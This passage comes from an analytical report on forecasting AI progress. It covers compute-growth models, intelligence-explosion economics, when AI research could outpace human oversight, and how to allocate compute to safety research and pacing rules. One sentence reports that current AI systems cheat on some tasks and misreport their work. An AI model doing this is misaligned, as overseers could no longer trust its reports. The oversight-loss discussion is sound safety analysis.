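E is the compute used for experiments, λ describes how much it helps, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

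growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, C and E grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so past data are enough to estimate it:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

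Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
| --- | --- |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
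| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because a larger share of the progress towards them happens after it begins. The delays are also longer if extra compute becomes less useful at larger scales. With diminishing returns estimated from the paper's data, the delay in reaching 50% success on one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods barely differ from one size to the next. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for inefficient training. With that slope, γ ≈ 0.45, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The evidence is limited because they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks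 and because the largest models fell somewhat below the line. Better data are scarce. Only seven systems in Costa's sample have both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

This test cannshow whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, because it holds the methods fixed. Whitfill and colleagues examined that assumption separately by adding human researchers to their model, using OpenAI's staff growth of about 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding researchers makes little difference because their number grows much more slowly than compute, even though this version gives labour two-thirds of the weight. Kwa gives labour only 12–35%.

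If AI did the research, labour could grow as fast as compute or faster, and the rule would no longer hold. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude this possibility. At the opposite extreme, algorithmic progress would continue at its past rate regardless of compute. Their estimates imply that halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

### Which dates depend on the FLOP range

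The next table applies both assumptions to runs within a factor of three of 1e29 FLOP at the end of 2030. It shows how long a 100-fold increase in the time horizon would take, starting from the seven-month doubling time. It uses the largest run's compute as a stand-in for research compute and compares the growth in the largest run's compute since Grok 4 with the past trend of 5× a year.

| Largest run at the end of 2030 | Growth in compute per year | If algorithmic progress slows with compute | If algorithmic progress continues at its past rate |
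| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3e28 FLOP | 2.1× | 8.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 1e29 FLOP | 2.6× | 6.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 3e29 FLOP | 3.2× | 5.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 3.5e30 FLOP (past trend) | 5× | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

The dates for 3e28 and 3e29 FLOP differ by three years under the first assumption and about ten months under the second. How much a FLOP forecast affects these dates therefore depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments, which nobody has measured well at the frontier.

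Forecasts for the next two years depend little on the FLOP range for 2030. If an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028, as in Kokotajlo's April forecast, companies have already planned most of the chip production and data centres it will need. Compute matters more for later dates. AI Futures Project assumes that compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, which gives the distribution a longer tail of late dates. At 2.6× a year, compute grows tenfold in 2.4 years, but at 1.25× a year it takes more than ten years. In December 2025, Lifland's model had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder but a 90th percentile of 2062.

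In forecasts based on time horizons, the choice of threshold can shift the date as much as the FLOP range does. Kokotajlo has asked whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years is a 1,200-fold increase, or about ten doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the longer threshold would be reached nearly three and a half years after the shorter one.

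## When AI development could outpace human oversight

An AI system that could do nearly all AI research would not by itself mean that people had lost track of the work. That also depends on how fast people can check it. The claim that AI development could outpace human oversight covers at least three situations:

- AI systems produce research faster than people can review it.
- AI systems build a successor with no human involvement.
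- People can no longer judge whether the work is sound, however long they look at it.

Each can happen without the others. A company could have far more AI-written code than its staff can read, even if they could understand any given piece. An AI system could build a successor unaided, and people could still audit the result afterwards.

AI developers can check in three ways whether their work is outpacing human oversight, mostly using records that only they have. They can count how many changes enter their training software before a person has read them. They can record whether people made any decisions between the start of a project and the finished model. They can also test their reviewers' judgement by planting known errors in AI-produced research and seeing how many the reviewers find.

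None of these points corresponds to a specific amount of training compute. A company could train a model with 1e29 FLOP and still check everything the model does, while a competitor hands its research over to a model trained with 1e27 FLOP.

The usual term for AI that improves AI, "recursive self-improvement", is ambiguous. METR noted in July 2026 that some people use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems can keep speeding up progress on their own, without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because new ideas may get harder to find or another input may run short.

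### From more compute to less oversight

Predicting a loss of oversight from a compute forecast requires four assumptions: compute keeps growing, the additional compute produces capable research agents, those agents speed up AI progress, and human review does not speed up as much.

Existing plans for chips and data centres support the first assumption for about two years. Growth will probably slow after that, but a slowdown would not rule out a loss of oversight. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software improvements, which AI systems could make on existing chips and use almost immediately. Its contributors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

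The evidence for capable research agents is fairly strong. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Some tentative extrapolations cited by Chan and colleagues suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. But current systems cheat on some tasks and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

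Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reach expert level without costing more to run than they do today, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. The most disputed step in the argument is how much this extra labour would speed up research.

### Can labour replace compute?

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats AI labour as compute times efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is compute and A is efficiency, progress then follows

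dA/dt ∝ C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ describes the benefit of extra labour, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant compute, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress on existing chips accelerates if λ is greater than β. Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent.

More copies of an AI may not be enough if AI still cannot do some tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates gains that let a chip do more AI research from gains that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. It does not account for the compute needed for experiments, which could also be a bottleneck.

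Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include that bottleneck with a standard formula from economics:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The crucial number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing company raises its compute-to-labour ratio by σ percent. A high σ means labour and compute can easily replace each other.

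When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, no matter how much labour is available. The next table shows how much research would speed up with fixed compute, assuming equal weights on labour and compute.

| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 3.7× | 4.5× | 5× |
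| 0.83 | 6× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | 32× | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 35× | 330× | no ceiling |

Continuing acceleration requires more than a one-time speed-up. According to Whitfill and Wu, if σ is below 1, progress on fixed chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, λ only has to exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × λ must exceed β, which is a stricter condition because labour is only part of research effort.

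### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies greatly increased their compute per employee. The resulting estimate of σ = 2.58 suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer large experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

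The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter as long as it stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run. The second calculation holds training compute constant, which leaves only headcount to vary, so an estimate near zero mostly means that headcount didn't change with relative prices.

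Epoch AI has cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing to argue that a software-only acceleration could end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, disputes this use of the figure. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could increase labour a thousandfold or more. The data also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher because companies reorganize production around the more abundant input.

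Forethought also argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the largest scale count, and that their number stays fixed. Forethought replies that the number of these experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good argument against a strict limit but a weaker one against a partial limit, since the number of researchers and the total compute for smaller experiments grew rapidly in the same period.

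Forethought's preferred range for σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is about 0.83 to 1. In that range, compute would matter little at first but could become a serious limit once labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. Its note gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

The forecast also depends on the weight given to compute. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for λ ÷ β in three areas of AI research, from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. But according to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's work, compute bottlenecks reduce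 the effective return about threefold, to below 1. That calculation uses σ = 1 and gives compute two-thirds of the weight, so only a third of the benefit of extra labour remains. The same research therefore supports either acceleration or a gradual slowdown, depending on how much experiments matter.

Developing the scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues identified may also require larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping until training compute catches up.

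### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They ask how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity, and whether that produces a larger gain in the next round. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks, and estimate the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The remaining factor, the response of research productivity to capability, must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or roughly 0.15, which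 means one extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show any productivity gain from AI. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

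Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and several of its inputs could change the conclusion:

| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency grows 10× a year instead of 3× | The threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate |
| Staff productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | The estimate falls to 4% |
| Productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four | The latest gains are 19% a point, above the 15% threshold |

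The first change uses Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training. The second uses the top of the 1.4–2× range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think staff productivity overstates the overall gain in research, because labour is only one input. These points favour the conclusion that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each capability gain to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may hide a recent change.

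Acceleration could also begin and then stop. AI might be able to improve only some of the algorithms used in training. Once those are fast, the others would limit any further speedup. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, if a piece of software already achieves 50% of a chip's possible speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI might also get much better at optimizing code without getting much better at work that is harder to measure. METR's note, which shares two authors with the paper, finds none of these reasons overwhelming and says a long, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

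Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent support.

### What AI companies measure

Anthropic has published the most figures on research automation. It reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. The number of lines each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures measure code output, but they don't show who chose the research direction or whether the code made models better.

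A more relevant measure is the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1% to 26% at Anthropic between March and August 2026. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People also still supervised it at a high level, so even a share of 100% would not show that Claude had built a successor alone.

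OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, but OpenAI did not say what the share was. The growth suggests that its researchers find the agents valuable, but agents could use much more compute without producing proportionally more results.

Direct comparisons between AI and people give mixed results. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. METR used a harder test, a public contest in which people had made the training of a small language model 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. The Decoder reported that six AI models,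 with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small contributions, while $10,000 of human work would have bought a gain of about 4% at METR's estimated rate. The models started from a highly optimized version, so the result may partly reflect how little room for improvement was left.

In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Clark has since put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. That is a different question from METR's, and a system that could build a successor unaided might still work under human direction.

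### Whether human review can keep up

Faster AI doesn't speed up the whole research process equally. If people need a share h of the original working time for review, and AI makes everything else s times as fast, the total speed-up is

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can become. If human review takes 20% of the time and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole process becomes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the process would be only five times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

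When AI development has to wait for human review, the delay protects oversight as long as the company insists on the review. Development outpaces human oversight only when the company accepts work with less checking or hands the checking to AI. Companies choose whether to do either, though competition gives them a reason to.

AI can help with review, but Chan and colleagues say that relying on AI for oversight is an unsolved problem. They also say that recent models have become harder to oversee. People may also lose the expertise to find problems as they do less of the research themselves. However, AI may first speed up work that is easy to check. If an AI system writes a faster version of training software, an engineer can time it and compare its outputs with the original's. It takes longer to find out whether a new model design will still work at a much larger scale.

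Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In one, progress stalls, and in another, AI improves itself without people. Anthropic thinks it is on the path between them, where people still control the direction and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do today. Nobody could read all of it, so human review could fall behind well before AI builds a successor without people.

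### Moving compute to safety research

If faster research leaves less time to find problems, developers could devote more compute to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether this compute should be taken from serving customers or from research that makes AI more capable.

Gan's model starts with an Automated Coder and ends 18 months later with an AI that outperforms top human experts. The developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of people losing control of AI, so early work reduces more of the later risk.

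In the main scenario, that risk is 75% over the whole period. Taking compute from customers and spending more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Customers lose about two months' worth of services over the 18 months. Capability research keeps its share of compute, so every advance still arrives on its original date.

Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays better models and prolongs exposure to risky ones. Whether it is better to take compute from capability research or from customers depends on how much of the research compute customers could use after the 18 months. If they could use all of it, finishing early is valuable and customers should give up the compute. If they could use none of it, capability research should contribute too. The answer also changes if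 capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute. Gan estimates that paying customers account for at most 27–38% of Anthropic's compute spending, so a real developer may be close to that threshold.

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, so the percentages are not forecasts. This choice assumes that safety research works well. Gan also assumes that a regulator can enforce the split and that the danger ends when the 18 months are over.

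### What pacing proposals would change

Gan's model also shows why a fixed limit on capability research's share of compute may slow development only a little. Halving that share lowers research speed by about 29%, because the model assumes speed grows with the square root of compute. Completion then takes 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute were not growing, the delay would be 7.5 months. To hold the pace constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit the growth of compute.

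The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to safety research that outsiders can inspect. It has also proposed limits on which models a company may use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk. Limiting the models would directly weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A limit on the FLOP of a single training run would not necessarily do so, because a company could still use existing models to improve its algorithms through many smaller experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to use the time gained from slower progress for safety research.

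If one company slows down alone, it might only let a competitor take the lead. Anthropic has therefore called for a way to slow or pause AI development, one that several companies and countries could verify. Outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, and cloud companies can tell training from inference. But safety research is much harder to tell from capability research, and the same work may serve both.

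Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how fast capabilities may increase, and emergency options to pause particular research workloads at data centres. They also want developers to report how much of their research AI does, and how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders could use these reports to help estimate whether the need to run experiments limits the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compares their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
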